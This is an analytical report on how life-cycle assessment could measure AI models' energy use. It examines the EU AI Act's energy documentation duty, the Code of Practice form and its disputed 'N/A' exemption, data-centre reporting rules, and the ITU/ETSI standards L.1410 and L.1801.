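# Life-cycle energy accounting for AI models and what mandatory disclosure would need to specify

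## Life-cycle assessment and the companies behind an AI answer

Published estimates of the energy used to produce one chatbot answer differ by up to a hundredfold. Bahi (2026) compiled 134 published estimates for AI tasks in the *TokWatt* database and traced most of that gap to researchers counting different parts of the system and different units of work.

A government that wants AI developers to report their energy use has to tell them what to count. Makers of other products can use life-cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up the resources a product uses and the harm it causes, from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the two basic standards. ISO 14040 (current edition 2006) gives the principles, and ISO 14044 gives the detailed requirements. ISO 14040 defines "product" to include services, so an assessment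 can cover an AI answer. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has adapted the method to computing equipment and, in its *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), to AI.

ISO's standard, however, is "not intended for contractual or regulatory purposes", according to its scope clause, which the American Society for Quality reprints in *Environmental management* (2014). Analysts who follow the standard make many choices to suit the particular study. If a law left those choices to each company, the reported figures would not be comparable.

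### An office printer in four steps

Suppose two departments share an office printer and somebody asks how much energy a printed page takes. An analyst would start by defining the goal and scope: what the study is for, who will rely on it and what it covers. The scope includes the functional unit, which is the defined amount of service the result refers to. "A page" is too vague, since a colour photograph takes far more toner than a memo, so the analyst might choose one side of A4 in black text. The analyst also draws the system boundary, the list of activities and equipment that count. It could include only the electricity the printer uses, or also the paper, the toner and the printer's embodied impact, meaning the energy or emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware rather than running it. Under ETSI's *Methodology for environmental Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) of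 Information and Communication Technology* (2025), the analyst should not drop a whole stage of the life cycle at the outset. Leaving out a process because it is too small to change the result, known as cut-off, requires some evidence that it is small. The analyst could probably leave out the printer's cardboard box, but not the paper.

The next step is the inventory, the collection of quantities. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine draws electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the amount it uses over a period. A machine that draws 500 watts for two hours uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh). Suppose the printer draws 500 watts while printing and 10 watts on standby, and prints 30,000 pages a year at 1,500 pages an hour. Printing takes 20 hours and uses 10 kWh, while standby uses 87 kWh over the other 8,740 hours. From the same correct meter readings,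 an analyst would get 0.33 watt-hours per page by counting only printing and 3.2 watt-hours, about ten times as much, by including standby.

The standby electricity serves both departments, so dividing it between them requires an allocation rule. If sales prints 20,000 of the pages and accounts prints 10,000, a split by pages gives accounts 29 kWh of standby. An equal split gives it 44 kWh, which raises the figure for an accounts page from 3.2 to 4.7 watt-hours. Metering cannot determine which split is right. AI companies face both problems on a far larger scale, because they keep machines switched on in reserve (idle capacity) and often run several services on the same equipment.

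Data centres also use electricity for cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.2 means 0.2 kWh of overhead for every kWh of computing. The printer would have the same ratio if it stood in a closet whose air conditioner used another 20 kWh a year. *Measuring what matters* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives typical values of 1.1 to 1.3 for the largest cloud companies and an average of 1.6 for traditional data centres.

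Impact assessment, the third step, turns the inventory into environmental effects. To estimate the climate effect, the analyst multiplies the electricity use by the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. The result is in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. With ITU's round figures of 0.05 kg per kWh for France and 0.8 kg for Poland, the printer's 97 kWh cause about 5 kg of emissions in Paris and 78 kg in Warsaw.

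The last step is interpretation, in which the analyst decides what conclusions the results support. Here, standby uses far more energy than printing under either allocation rule, so a sleep mode would save more than a faster print engine. The analyst may also have to return to an earlier step, for example to redraw a boundary that left out standby after discovering how much energy it uses.

ISO 14040 also allows a life-cycle inventory study, which omits the third step. An energy disclosure is a narrow study of this kind, because electricity is only one line of the inventory. Two AI providers could report the same number of kilowatt-hours but differ sixteenfold in emissions if one ran its machines in France and the other in Poland.

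### Product or company, share or change

The same electricity can count towards both a product footprint, which covers one good or service over its life, and an organisation's footprint, which covers everything a company does, usually in a year. ETSI's guidelines for AI apply LCA only to products and refer companies to other standards for their organisational footprints. The best known of these standards is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) explains that Scope 1 covers direct emissions from what the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain and in the use of its products. Emissions from computation in a developer's own data centre normally fall under Scope 1 or 2, while those from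 the same computation on rented cloud machines fall under Scope 3. A developer that moved from its own machines to rented ones could therefore report a large drop in Scope 2 emissions even if each answer used as much energy as before.

The footprint per answer and the company's total footprint can also move in opposite directions. If the energy used per answer halves while the number of answers triples, total energy use rises by 50%. A law that requires companies to disclose only one of these figures will leave out information readers probably want.

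Company accounts also show the problems with leaving boundaries open. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, in *What is GHG Accounting?* (2023), traces the accounts' problems to the Protocol's decision to apply product LCA rules to whole companies. The Protocol also gave companies so much freedom over boundaries that each company's inventory has in effect been custom-made. That was perhaps tolerable while reporting was voluntary and mainly served companies' own managers.

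Neither kind of account specifies whether its figure is a share of existing emissions or a change in total emissions. *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) distinguishes attributional methods, which divide existing emissions among products or companies by a rule, from consequential methods, which estimate how much a decision changes total emissions. (The institute that published the article now prefers "allocational" to "attributional".) In Brander's example, Scotch whisky distillers began burning their leftover grain in place of fossil fuel, and the emissions in their company inventories fell. Livestock farmers who had used the grain as feed then had to buy more soy meal, and the extra soy contributed to deforestation in other countries. The distillers' inventories were correct by their own rules but did not include these effects.

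The printer shows the same split. Under attributional accounting, a page takes 3.2 watt-hours, including its share of standby energy. One extra page adds only 0.33 watt-hours, because the printer would have been on standby anyway. But if enough extra pages lead the office to buy a second printer, they also add that machine's standby energy and embodied impact. Extra questions to a chatbot work in much the same way. A few more can run on existing machines, but enough of them lead somebody to build another data centre.

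A disclosure of the energy a model uses is an attributional product figure. It starts from metered or estimated electricity use over a past period and assigns part of it to the model by rule. (A developer's total electricity use would also be attributional, but for an organisation.) This is the sensible choice for a legal duty. Brander points out that attributional methods work from clear boundary rules and that their results can, in theory, add up to the total without gaps or double counting, whereas a consequential estimate depends on a hypothetical scenario that nobody can meter. However, readers cannot use the disclosed figure to work out how much electricity would be saved if people asked fewer questions.

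### Training and inference

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, using large amounts of data, to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. A chatbot generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires computation. Accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do most of the computation in both training and inference.

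Training a model resembles manufacturing a printer, and inference resembles printing. The comparison is imperfect because developers often continue training a model after people have begun to use it. According to Kim and colleagues, inference may account for more than 90 per cent of the computing over the life of a large language model. The share for any one model depends on how much it is used, however, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed method for companies that buy AI services, notes that no developer of a leading model discloses total use.

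The basic sum is the same for both activities, and Kim and colleagues write it as

energy = power × running time × PUE.

Equipment that draws 1,000 watts for one second, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, uses 0.33 watt-hours, close to the 0.34 watt-hours that Bahi takes as the reference value for a short chat answer. A billion such answers a day would use 340 megawatt-hours daily, or a steady draw of about 14 megawatts. An energy disclosure gives total use over a period, but grid planners need the power figure because lines and power stations have to meet demand at every moment.

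### Who can measure what

Suppose a customer types a question into an insurance company's chat assistant. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. It bought the assistant from a software firm, which had adapted a general-purpose model from a provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The model runs on machines belonging to a host, here a cloud company, which rents space from a data-centre operator. Other firms made the servers and their chips, and a network operator carries the question and the answer. Each of these companies has its own meters and records.

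| Who | Can measure or count | Has to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| User | Electricity of the phone or laptop | Everything beyond it |
| Network operator | Electricity of its own equipment; total traffic | How much of the traffic belongs to AI services |
| Deployer | Messages, tokens, user licences, spending | Energy per answer; energy of training |
| Company that adapts the model | Length of its own training runs; requests from its customers | Electricity of rented machines; energy of the original training |
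| Model provider | Its training runs; tokens on the services it operates | Electricity and overhead of rented machines; use of copies that others run |
| Cloud host | Electricity of its servers, including idle ones; which customer has which machine | What customers compute on machines they rent; overhead of a building it leases |
| Data-centre operator | Electricity entering the building; cooling and other overhead; supply to each tenant | What the tenants' machines are doing |
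| Server maker | Energy of assembly; power draw in its own tests | Energy of making the chips; how hard the owner runs the server |
| Chip maker | Energy of its own factories; the chip's rated power | Energy of its suppliers; how hard the owner runs the chip |

One company can fill several rows. Google develops the Gemini models, hosts them and runs data centres, so Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, could take measurements that few outsiders could. They matched every model that serves the Gemini app to the machines assigned to it and took readings from the machines' power supplies. They then added the energy used by idle machines and building overhead, and arrived at 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt. They left out external networks and users' devices, because Google does not control them, and postponed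 training to later work. A provider that rents its machines would have to assemble an equivalent figure from the records of two or three companies.

Deployers are in the weakest position of the businesses in the table. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) presents a method for them based on what a bill contains, because they don't have the provider's energy data. The big cloud companies offer customers emissions-reporting tools, but as of October 2026 none of these broke AI use down by model, and no major provider published its inference energy per token.

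Deployers can measure more of the energy use of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because they can run it on their own machines and meter the electricity. *VERA* (2026), a dashboard for assessing AI systems under European Union law, includes one such reading, 0.0169 kWh for one set of tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Deployers may still have no way to measure the energy used in training.

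Outsiders who study closed models mostly have to calculate energy use rather than measure it. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial AI services, has no access to the providers' data centres, so it models energy from the chip's rated power, an assumed level of use, the PUE and the speed at which tokens arrive. For each assumed input, somebody in the table knows the true value. The errors can be large. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites research on open-weight models in which benchmarks overstated inference energy by 4 to 20 times because they missed savings that appear only in large-scale service, such as those from processing many requests together.

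Providers might therefore look better if they published more. But they have commercial reasons not to, since knowing how many requests they process together and what share of the time their chips are busy would help a competitor. Among the sources in Bahi's database, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI publish figures per query. OpenAI gives no method for its figure, and Mistral reports emissions and water but not energy.

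## What current law asks AI developers and data centres to report

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires many providers to record how much energy their models use, but does not require them to publish the figure. It entered into force in August 2024. Separate EU rules cover data centres, and a California law covers the emissions of large companies, but a model's energy use can rarely be worked out from figures for a whole building or company.

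### The energy clause in the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* describes these as models that are trained on large amounts of data and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (text reprinted in *AI Act Documents*). A provider that does not know the consumption may base its figure on the computational resources used.

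The Annex adds nothing more about energy. Suppose a provider trains a chatbot model on rented machines. In the final training run, the accelerators use 5,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the rest of the servers use 2,000. A PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 8,400. Trial runs and abandoned versions use another 8,400, for a total of 16,800. Inference in the model's first year on the market takes another 30,000. The provider could write down 5,000 MWh, 46,800 MWh or several figures in between, and defend any of them as the model's energy consumption.

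The Annex does not specify whether inference counts, which machines to include, when the period starts and ends, whether the figure should be a total or an amount per answer, or what unit of energy to use. A single number would satisfy its wording, although lawyers at White & Case describe the duty as providing "a breakdown" of energy consumption.

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, is another borderline item. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for Bloomz-7B, a small open model: 51,686 kWh for the original training and another 7,571 kWh for fine-tuning. Leaving out fine-tuning would lower the total by about an eighth.

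A provider has to show the energy figure only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities, and only when the AI Office asks. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of information, listed in Annex XII, which does not include an energy figure. The insurer with the chat assistant and its customers would therefore not receive the figure under this duty.

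The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. A model that reached the EU market after that date needs its documentation from the day of release. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, by which time they may have withdrawn many of them. The Act also exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. This exemption is awkward because training energy is the one figure that users of an open model cannot meter themselves.

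The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began. The power covers intentional or negligent infringements, and I don't expect it to be much use against a provider that chose the narrowest defensible reading of a vague clause.

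The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing most of the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It left Article 53, Annex XI and the fines for model providers unchanged. Under Article 53(5), the Commission can still adopt a delegated act to set methods for measuring and calculating energy use, with the stated aim of documentation that authorities can compare and verify. A delegated act is a detailed rule that supplements a law without a full new legislative procedure, though Parliament or the Council can block it within three months. Such an act could fill most of the gaps by defining the boundary, the period and the unit, but it probably could not make the figure public, because Article 53 provides for disclosure to authorities on request.

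### What the Code of Practice adds

For now, the most detailed instructions are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which industry, civil society and academics helped draw up to help providers comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, includes a Model Documentation Form that covers everything in Annexes XI and XII. Four of the form's items relate to energy, and two of those use floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip carries out.

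| Item | What the AI Office can request | What national authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | MWh, to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" | The same |
| Computation used for inference | Floating-point operations for a benchmark task, to at least two significant figures | The same |
| Computation used for training | Floating-point operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
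| Training time | Calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months |

The form specifies the unit for training energy and separates training from inference, but the provider decides what counts as training. In the example above, the provider could enter anything from 5,000 to 16,800 MWh, to two significant figures. It must also describe its method, and the form recommends 100 words for this. An official who read two such descriptions might learn that the figures were not comparable, but would have no way to convert one into the other.

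A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model documents only the modification. It also names the original model, so the AI Office could in principle add the two energy figures.

For inference, the provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports how much computation it takes and on what hardware. The form does not require an energy figure. According to a footnote, inference energy "depends on more than just the model itself", so the form covers only what depends on the model. Inference energy does also depend on the chips, the idle capacity and the building, but so does training energy, which the form requires in megawatt-hours. The footnote's reasoning works better for a model that other companies run on their own machines than for a provider's own chatbot, whose electricity the provider or its host can meter.

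The number of operations is a poor measure of energy use. The form gives 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations as a sample entry. An Nvidia A100, a widely used accelerator, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second and is rated at 400 watts. At that speed and power, it would finish in 27 minutes and use 0.18 kWh. But chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the speed and the same power, the A100 would use 1.8 kWh for the same entry on the form.

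### The dispute over "N/A"

The most contested part of the form concerns providers that rent their machines. A provider that cannot estimate its training energy because a "compute or hardware provider" has not supplied critical information may enter "N/A", but must then state what type of information it lacks.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected to the exemption as soon as the Code was final. Bertuzzi reported in July that he considered it a violation of the Act and wanted the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). In October Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, arguing that the exemption contradicts the binding text and makes the transparency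 duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

He has a good case under the text of Annex XI, which provides for an estimate from computational resources when a provider does not know its energy use, and contains no exemption. A defender of the Code could reply that "known or estimated" covers only what a provider knows or can estimate, and that an explained gap is better than an invented number. It would also be harsh to fine a provider because its host refused to answer a question.

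But a provider that can complete the rest of the form can nearly always estimate its energy use. The sample entry for training time is 400,000 days of use on A100 chips and 200,000 on H100 chips. At their rated powers of 400 and 700 watts, those chips would use about 7,200 MWh. This estimate is crude, because chips do not always draw their rated power and the sum omits the rest of the servers and the building, but it is far more informative than "N/A". On a strict reading, the exemption should hardly ever apply. However, the Code does not define "critical information", and the provider is the first to judge whether it has enough.

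The Commission did not defend the exemption on its merits. It replied that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it general validity across the EU. (Approval without a change to the form would presumably have strengthened the exemption as well.)

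Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to address the energy question itself, explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and say how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act.

The July amendments removed that last option while the inquiry was still open. The European Parliament and Council deleted the power to approve codes in this way, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the obligations in Article 53, which seems hard to do without looking at them one by one.

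Anjinho closed the inquiry in October. She encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to act, so the outcome did not itself change the form.

Providers that enter "N/A" still take some legal risk. Oliver and Bommasani state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could accept that a provider followed the Code but find that it failed to document its energy consumption.

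### Whether the Act already covers inference

In October 2024, before the Code existed, Ebert and colleagues wrote that the Act's energy reporting did not address inference. They proposed bringing it back into scope by reinterpreting the Act, without amending it. If their interpretation is correct, the Commission could require inference figures under the present law. If not, a provider could lawfully omit what may be the larger part of its model's energy use.

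The wording of Annex XI gives some support to the view that the Act covers inference energy. The item just before the energy clause is limited to the computational resources "used to train the model", while the energy clause refers to the consumption "of the model" without that limit. A court may well conclude that the legislature intended the difference. The Code's footnote also treats training and inference together as making up the model's energy consumption, so the form relies on the same reading of the Act even though it omits inference energy.

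There are also arguments against reading the requirement as covering inference. The list that contains both items begins with a description of the model and information about its development, which suggests a record of how the provider made the model rather than how people later used it. The provider must also have the documentation ready when it releases the model, before customers have used it. A total for inference would have to come through later updates, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a reporting year.

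A provider could have a forecast or a test result ready at release. It could, for example, report the energy its model used to answer a fixed set of questions on stated hardware. That would help buyers compare models, but it would not show how much electricity a popular service consumed. The broader reading of the Act, under which inference counts, seems better, mainly because of the contrast between the two neighbouring items. But that reading leaves open whether the provider must report a test result or an annual total, and how it should account for copies of the model that other companies run.

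### The Commission's search for a method

In April and May 2026 the Commission consulted developers, deployers and suppliers of components and services for a study it had commissioned on energy-efficient, low-emission AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* lists the intended products as a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives and the design of a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

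The consultation covered both training and inference, which is broader than the energy figure in the Code's form. It included questions about whether companies could obtain the data they need and which indicators of AI performance were suitable. The first question is central to the "N/A" dispute. If providers report that hosts withhold electricity data, the Commission could either keep the exemption or look for a way to make hosts supply it. The second matters for the label, because a model that uses little energy but gives poor answers should not get a good rating. The AI Office said it would publish an aggregated summary of the responses.

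A label would need a much stricter method than the documentation, because buyers can't ask follow-up questions about an odd figure, as the officials who receive the documentation can. The Commission described a label only as a possibility, and consulting on one does not create a duty to carry it.

Article 40 of the Act also requires the Commission to request technical standards on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk AI systems consume over their life cycle, and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. "Energy-efficient development" is narrower than "energy consumption of the model", so a standard might meet the request for general-purpose models without covering inference.

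These standards are late. In mid-2026, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Energy and resource efficiency* noted that the standards bodies had not delivered them and that the detailed documentation requirements were therefore still undefined. The July amendments added a request for further standards to Article 40, but that request concerns high-risk systems that also fall under EU product-safety laws and does not cover energy.

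Whoever writes the standards will make many of the choices the Act left open. The European Ombudsman has also asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The drafters can build on a voluntary life-cycle standard for AI systems that ITU and ETSI published in 2026 (L.1801 / ES 204 135).

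### What data centres report

The EU has been more successful at specifying measurements for buildings. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a delegated regulation of 2024, operators report every year on each data centre whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Ebert and colleagues list energy and water consumption, renewable energy use and waste heat reuse among the required data. Operators report to an EU database, directly or through a national scheme. The Commission uses the data to calculate indicators such as PUE, which it publishes in aggregate.

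The rules require operators to measure the energy of their computing equipment at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that keeps the machines running if the grid fails. Operators without one measure at the power distribution units or at another point they specify. In a study for the Commission, experts considered meters closer to the machines, which might have been more accurate, but rejected them as impractical, partly because operators that rent out space often have no access to their tenants' equipment. Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring AI energy at the server level.

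Measuring at the chosen point suits the directive's purpose because it separates the energy for computing from the energy for cooling and other overhead, so it shows which buildings waste electricity. It does not show what the computers are doing. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt reports 100 gigawatt-hours for the year, of which 80 reach the computing equipment. A cloud company uses half of that for a chatbot, a video service and a bank's records, and forty other tenants share the rest. The report combines all of these uses in one number, so nobody can work out the chatbot's share without the cloud company's records.

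The chatbot may also have been trained in Iowa and run in both Ireland and Texas. The directive does not cover American data centres, so even a perfect breakdown of every European one would miss the energy used in Iowa and Texas. A data centre's figure could stand in for a model's only in an unusual case, such as when the data centre spent the whole reporting year training that one model.

Building reports can still supply one part of the calculation, the PUE, which is 1.25 in the Frankfurt example. A provider that knows how much electricity its servers used needs the PUE to account for the building's overhead.

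The 2024 regulation was the first phase of a common EU rating scheme for data centres, and a draft for the next phase followed in 2026. Such a rating could help a provider choose an efficient host, but it would not help anyone compare two models, because an inefficient model can run in an efficient data centre. If a model needs twice as much computation as another to produce the same answer, moving it from a data centre with a PUE of 1.5 to one with a PUE of 1.2 cuts its energy use by only a fifth.

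Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, goes further than the directive. It lowers the reporting threshold to 300 kilowatts and sets targets for PUE, renewable energy and heat reuse. It also requires operators to tell their customers once a year how much energy is directly attributable to them. Ebert and colleagues think this could help AI developers reduce their consumption. It would also make it harder for a provider to justify entering "N/A", at least if the provider rents space in the building itself. If it rents machines from a cloud company, the operator informs the cloud company, and the law would also need to require the cloud company to pass the figure on. A yearly total also cannot separate a three-month training run from whatever the same machines did in the other nine months.

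### Company emissions and voluntary reporting

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, passed in 2023, sets reporting requirements at the company level. As written, it requires US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and their Scope 3 emissions from 2027. Business groups challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

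This goes much further than the AI Act in one respect, because the public can see the figures. But even full compliance would reveal little about an individual model. A company such as Google or Microsoft would report one set of emissions for its offices, cloud services, advertising and AI together. A smaller developer that works only on AI would come closer to a usable figure, but it would still combine all its models and would not separate training from inference. The figures also measure emissions, which can fall while electricity use rises.

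A US federal bill, Senator Edward Markey's AI Environmental Impacts Act, was milder still. Introduced in February 2024, it would have commissioned a study of AI's environmental effects and brought companies and researchers together to identify the measurements and standards needed. Ebert and colleagues point out that its proposed reporting system was voluntary. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

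Article 95 of the AI Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, including energy-efficient programming and training. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that individual companies or their associations can draw up these codes. The codes are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress, but a company can replace an indicator that reflects badly on it or decline to take part. Google had similar freedom when it published a figure for the median text prompt and left training for later.

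## Which activities fall inside the system boundary

ITU and ETSI jointly maintain two standards that could supply the list of activities missing from the AI Act. L.1410 (ES 203 199 at ETSI) covers computing and telecommunications in general, and L.1801 (ES 204 135) applies it to AI systems. A law could copy much of both, but they were written for analysts who choose a question first and then draw the boundary to suit it.

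### Servers, networks and services

The current revision of ITU's *Methodology for environmental life cycle assessments of information and communication technology goods* (L.1410, 2024) applies to goods such as servers, to networks, and to services such as video calls. A network consists of goods, and a service runs on both. An analyst assessing a service therefore has to include the machines it runs on, but count each server only once, even if it is also part of a network.

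Goods, networks and services all have the same four life-cycle stages. Raw material acquisition covers mining and processing into materials such as copper wire. Production covers making the parts, assembling them, and manufacturing "support goods", mainly cooling and power equipment. Use covers the electricity for all this equipment and the work of the people who operate it. End-of-life treatment covers dismantling and recycling, or preparing a machine for a second owner. Every stage also includes transport and energy supply.

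ETSI's text classifies the activities within these stages as mandatory, recommended or optional. For a service, the materials, parts, assembly, electricity and recycling are mandatory. Support activities such as development, marketing and administration are recommended, including their offices and business trips. The rules conflict on data-centre infrastructure. The main table makes the manufacture of cooling and power equipment mandatory for services, but the clause on services makes it optional.

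For services, the analyst should also consider a checklist of eight items: hardware, software, consumables such as printer cartridges, site infrastructure, transport of goods, travel by people, storage of goods, and the working environment. Most of a chatbot's electricity would fall under hardware and site infrastructure.

The software item fits AI badly because L.1410 treats software development as work by people, whose impact comes from their buildings and travel. Developing a large AI model also includes training, which can use thousands of megawatt-hours. L.1410 even lets users of an operating system leave out the impact of developing it, because nobody can estimate each user's share with much confidence. If the same exemption applied to a widely used AI model, its customers could leave training out of their assessments. L.1801 closes this gap by requiring analysts to allocate a share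 of a foundation model's impact to the systems built on it, where a foundation model is a general model that others adapt.

### When an activity is small enough to leave out

Analysts can still exclude an activity inside the boundary by applying a cut-off, though under ETSI's rules they should avoid this as far as possible. Before leaving out a process, they have to consider its mass, energy and environmental significance, and keep it if it matters by any of these measures. For example, a gram of gold adds almost nothing to a server's mass, but it has to be included if mining it causes significant emissions.

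Analysts also have to consider the combined size of everything they leave out. Ten processes that each make up 1 per cent of the total look negligible individually but add up to a tenth of it. L.1410 refers to a targeted share that cut-offs must not exceed but doesn't give a number, so one analyst can allow 1 per cent and another 5. When the total is still unknown, analysts can compare the doubtful activities with the sum of those known to be important.

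Missing data is a poor reason for a cut-off, since the analyst can often estimate the missing quantity from known ones. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) examines a model trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. The study's boundary includes the computing nodes, temporary storage, system administration, the backup-power chain and cooling. It leaves out the building, maintenance labour and staff activity, all for lack of data. Under L.1410, missing data would not readily justify omitting a mandatory activity, but building construction and support activities are not mandatory for a service, so the omission would probably be acceptable.

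### Where training and deployment belong

ITU worked with ETSI on L.1801 and approved it in February 2026. ETSI put a technically equivalent text to its members for a vote in April. The ITU members that supported the work included Nokia, Orange, ZTE, two Chinese telecom operators and the French regulator ARCEP, but no leading AI developer. That may be why the standard covers hardware and data transmission thoroughly but includes little about how companies now develop large models.

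An AI system has its own life cycle, from inception (deciding what it should do) to retirement. L.1801 assigns each part of it to one of the four stages in L.1410:

| Life-cycle stage | Hardware | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material acquisition | Materials for the machines | Nothing |
| Production | Making the machines | Inception, design and development, initial training, testing before release |
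| Use | Installation, maintenance, cooling and lighting | Deployment, inference, monitoring, continuous learning, re-evaluation |
| End-of-life treatment | Dismantling and recycling | Retirement, including deletion or archiving of data |

Deployment means installing, releasing and configuring the system. Some other publications count it as part of the production stage, so ETSI recommends that analysts report which stage they assign it to. The choice changes the subtotals for each stage but not the total.

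The more important rule is that analysts must report training separately from everything else, and separate initial training from continuous learning, the further training that takes place while the system is in operation. The standard separates the two because companies can measure initial training, whereas figures for continuous learning rest on assumptions. That is true of a forecast made at release, but a yearly disclosure covers past energy use, and the provider or its host will have been able to meter both kinds of training by then.

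The line between production and use is also easy to move. Under L.1801, an updated system remains the same system unless the requirements set at inception change, in which case it becomes a new AI system with its own production stage. Suppose a provider spends 2,000 MWh on further training for a chatbot already on the market. That energy belongs to use if the purpose is to refresh the chatbot's knowledge, but it may belong to the production of a new system if the purpose is to add image generation. However, the provider writes the requirements and could make them so broad ("help users with any task") that no update would change them.

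The word "embodied" can also cause confusion. In this context it usually refers to making hardware. ETSI defines embodied emissions as those from every stage except use, a definition that would include initial training. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), which proposes a way to calculate the energy use of AI agents, applies "embodied energy" to training itself. If a law required companies to disclose embodied energy without defining it, one company could report the energy used by chip factories and another the energy used in training runs.

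### AI inside a fridge

L.1801 distinguishes three situations: a service that is entirely AI, such as a large language model; AI inside another computing product, such as a smartphone or an online booking service; and AI inside a product from another sector, such as a car or a lift. In each case, the analyst has to specify the boundary according to the goal of the assessment.

ETSI's main example is a smart fridge with two modes. In basic mode, it works like any other fridge. In enhanced mode, AI adjusts the temperature to the contents and the owner's preferences, which keeps food fresh for longer and may save energy. The functional unit is 200 litres of cooling space at 5°C for ten years. If the functional unit specifies only basic mode, the analyst should leave the AI out. If it specifies only enhanced mode, the analyst must include the AI. If it mentions no mode, the analyst should include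 the AI according to typical use.

Suppose a fridge's AI would use 5 kWh a year if it were always on, and a typical owner has it on 60 per cent of the time. Over ten years, the assessment would include 0 kWh for AI if the functional unit leaves it out, 50 kWh if it specifies that the AI is always on, or 30 kWh if it specifies typical use. Each result is a reasonable answer to a different question, but a manufacturer could keep AI out of its published figure by wording the functional unit to exclude it.

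A disclosure duty on model providers would reduce this problem. If the fridge sends requests to a model in a data centre, those requests are part of the model's inference, however the fridge's manufacturer words its functional unit. The provider would still miss the electricity used by a model running on a chip inside the fridge, because neither the provider nor its host has a meter there.

### Helper models and agents' tools

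One chatbot answer can involve several models. A small model called a router may first choose which larger model should respond, and safety models may check the question and the answer for harmful content. L.1801 has no specific rule for either. When several AI systems together provide the intended function, it requires the analyst to "clearly indicate" whether the assessment includes them, but does not by itself require the analyst to count every model.

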